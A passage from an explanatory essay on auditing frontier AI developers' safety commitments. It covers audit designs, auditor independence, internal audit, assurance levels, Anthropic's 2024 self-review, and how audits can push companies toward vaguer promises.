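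The minimalist package might do more harm than good. The accountants would compare board minutes with undefined promises and publish only that a review took place. A company could get some of the credit for a review without the public learning whether it had passed.

The other packages translate the framework into controls. In one of the researchers' examples, the objective is to keep a safety case accurate after a model's release, and the reviewer marks each of five controls yes or no. The controls include two designated monitors, a quarterly review of threats and a meeting after each release. They are easy to check, but a company could have all five in place and still have an outdated safety case. A good reviewer would also pick a recent change to the model and check whether the safety case reflects it.

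Another method is to grade a process's maturity on a five-level scale. If a company promises to forecast when its models will reach capability thresholds, level two means it makes forecasts regularly. Level three, often the target, means it makes them consistently and uses them in its decisions. Grades suit processes that never finish, but reviewers may disagree about where level two ends.

A serious objection to any of these designs is that the auditors may be weak. Homewood and colleagues rate six kinds of firm, and none scores high on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. The Big Four know how to conduct a review but understand little about frontier models, while evaluation firms understand the models but lack review experience. The researchers therefore favour combining the two. This supplies the missing knowledge but leaves both firms with a reason to please the client,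 especially if one of them also sells the client model evaluations. Employees may also withhold information because they fear retaliation or would lose money if a release were delayed. Private interviews and anonymous reporting would help them speak openly.

The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body, describes a narrower role for outsiders. Its members first assess what a model can do and then whether the safeguards work, mostly with internal teams. A third party can, "where appropriate", confirm a result, add an independent method or supply missing expertise. Such an assessment could give good evidence that the filters block what the company says they block, but a reviewer would still have to check what the company did with the result.

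Internal auditors could do much of this checking throughout the year. Schuett (2023) argues in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that they could find ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of risk and receive whistleblowers' reports. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) adds that existing assurance mostly covers narrow technical questions, and that Europe's Code of Practice requires an assurance role but lets each company decide how to organise it. Internal auditors can see more than external auditors, and they report to the board instead of the managers they examine. Schuett warns that senior managers may still capture them. Because internal auditors are employees, outsiders also have less reason to trust their conclusions.

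*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels to tell readers how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | What it means | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | The best of current practice | A starting point for frontier AI generally |
| AAL-2 | More access to private information, less reliance on the company's word and a broader look at the organisation | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
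| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | The auditor can rule out deception by the company on anything material | Research and pilots; not yet feasible |

These levels describe the strength of the evidence, so even an AAL-4 auditor who was certain that a company had hidden nothing might not know whether its safeguards were "sufficient".

The paper also calls for high-quality standards that don't turn into a "checkbox exercise". It recommends letting auditors define their own measures and criteria, partly because companies could otherwise choose tests they expect to pass. That protects neutrality but makes audits somewhat less reliable, since two auditors may define different criteria for the same company. The paper's other main proposal, a non-profit body modelled on the PCAOB, would reduce that problem by writing standards for auditors,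 subject to government approval. The body could also withdraw accreditation from auditors who did poor work. Audit findings would lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer held, for example after a major change to the model.

### A company that checked itself

Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, a year after adopting its first policy. Anthropic published four shortcomings:

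- It finished its latest evaluations three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced placeholder tasks named in the policy with others without changing the policy, which one reading of the text required.
- Some tests left out basic ways of getting the best from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step.
- Tests in one area were not designed to establish the safety buffer that the policy mentioned, which allowed for a sixfold increase in scale.

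Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. An outside reviewer could have confirmed the first from two dates but might have disagreed about the third, because a test that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities may miss a dangerous one. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing findings that nobody could have forced it to disclose, but it also chose what to look for and graded the results itself.

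Anthropic's current policy provides for an outside review about once a year, which the company says will focus on "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The reviewer could establish, for example, that staff had a way to report violations, including to an executive who does not answer to the officer in charge of the policy. Separate external reviewers would judge whether a risk report reached the right conclusion.

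### The incentive to promise less

Like the fines in Illinois, audits give developers a reason to make vaguer or weaker promises. Anthropic's self-review is a mild example. After missing the three-month deadline, the company extended it to six months and concluded, among other lessons, that its policies needed more flexibility. Its explanation that rushing tests makes them worse is reasonable, but a company that relaxes a requirement whenever it fails to meet it will always appear to comply.

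Developers also weaken promises when they face no audit. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in 2025, before any American law required an audit, that Anthropic might have abandoned an early commitment about ASL-4, a planned higher tier of its policy. Legal duties may make some promises last longer. One reason Anthropic gave for supporting California's law was that commitments "can't be abandoned quietly" under it. That protection does not cover promises a company puts in a separate voluntary policy.

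The simplest remedy for vague commitments is to count the vagueness against the company. Homewood and colleagues suggest that reviewers list the commitments that need further definition and say when they can't determine compliance.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Met | 22 | 15 |
| Missed | 3 | 0 |
| Too vague to test | 15 | 25 |

Between the two audits, the company reworded ten definite commitments using "may", including the three it had missed. An audit report that listed only missed commitments would therefore show an improvement from three to none. It would have to include the last row to show that the company could now be held to 15 commitments instead of 25.

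Publishing that row would embarrass a developer, but only a law or a standard that sets minimum commitments could stop it from deleting a promise altogether. Until one exists, buyers may have more influence. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that governments require audits when they buy AI, with stricter requirements for fields such as health and defence. A defence ministry could go further and specify which commitments the audit must cover, so that a developer with a vague framework would lose the contract.
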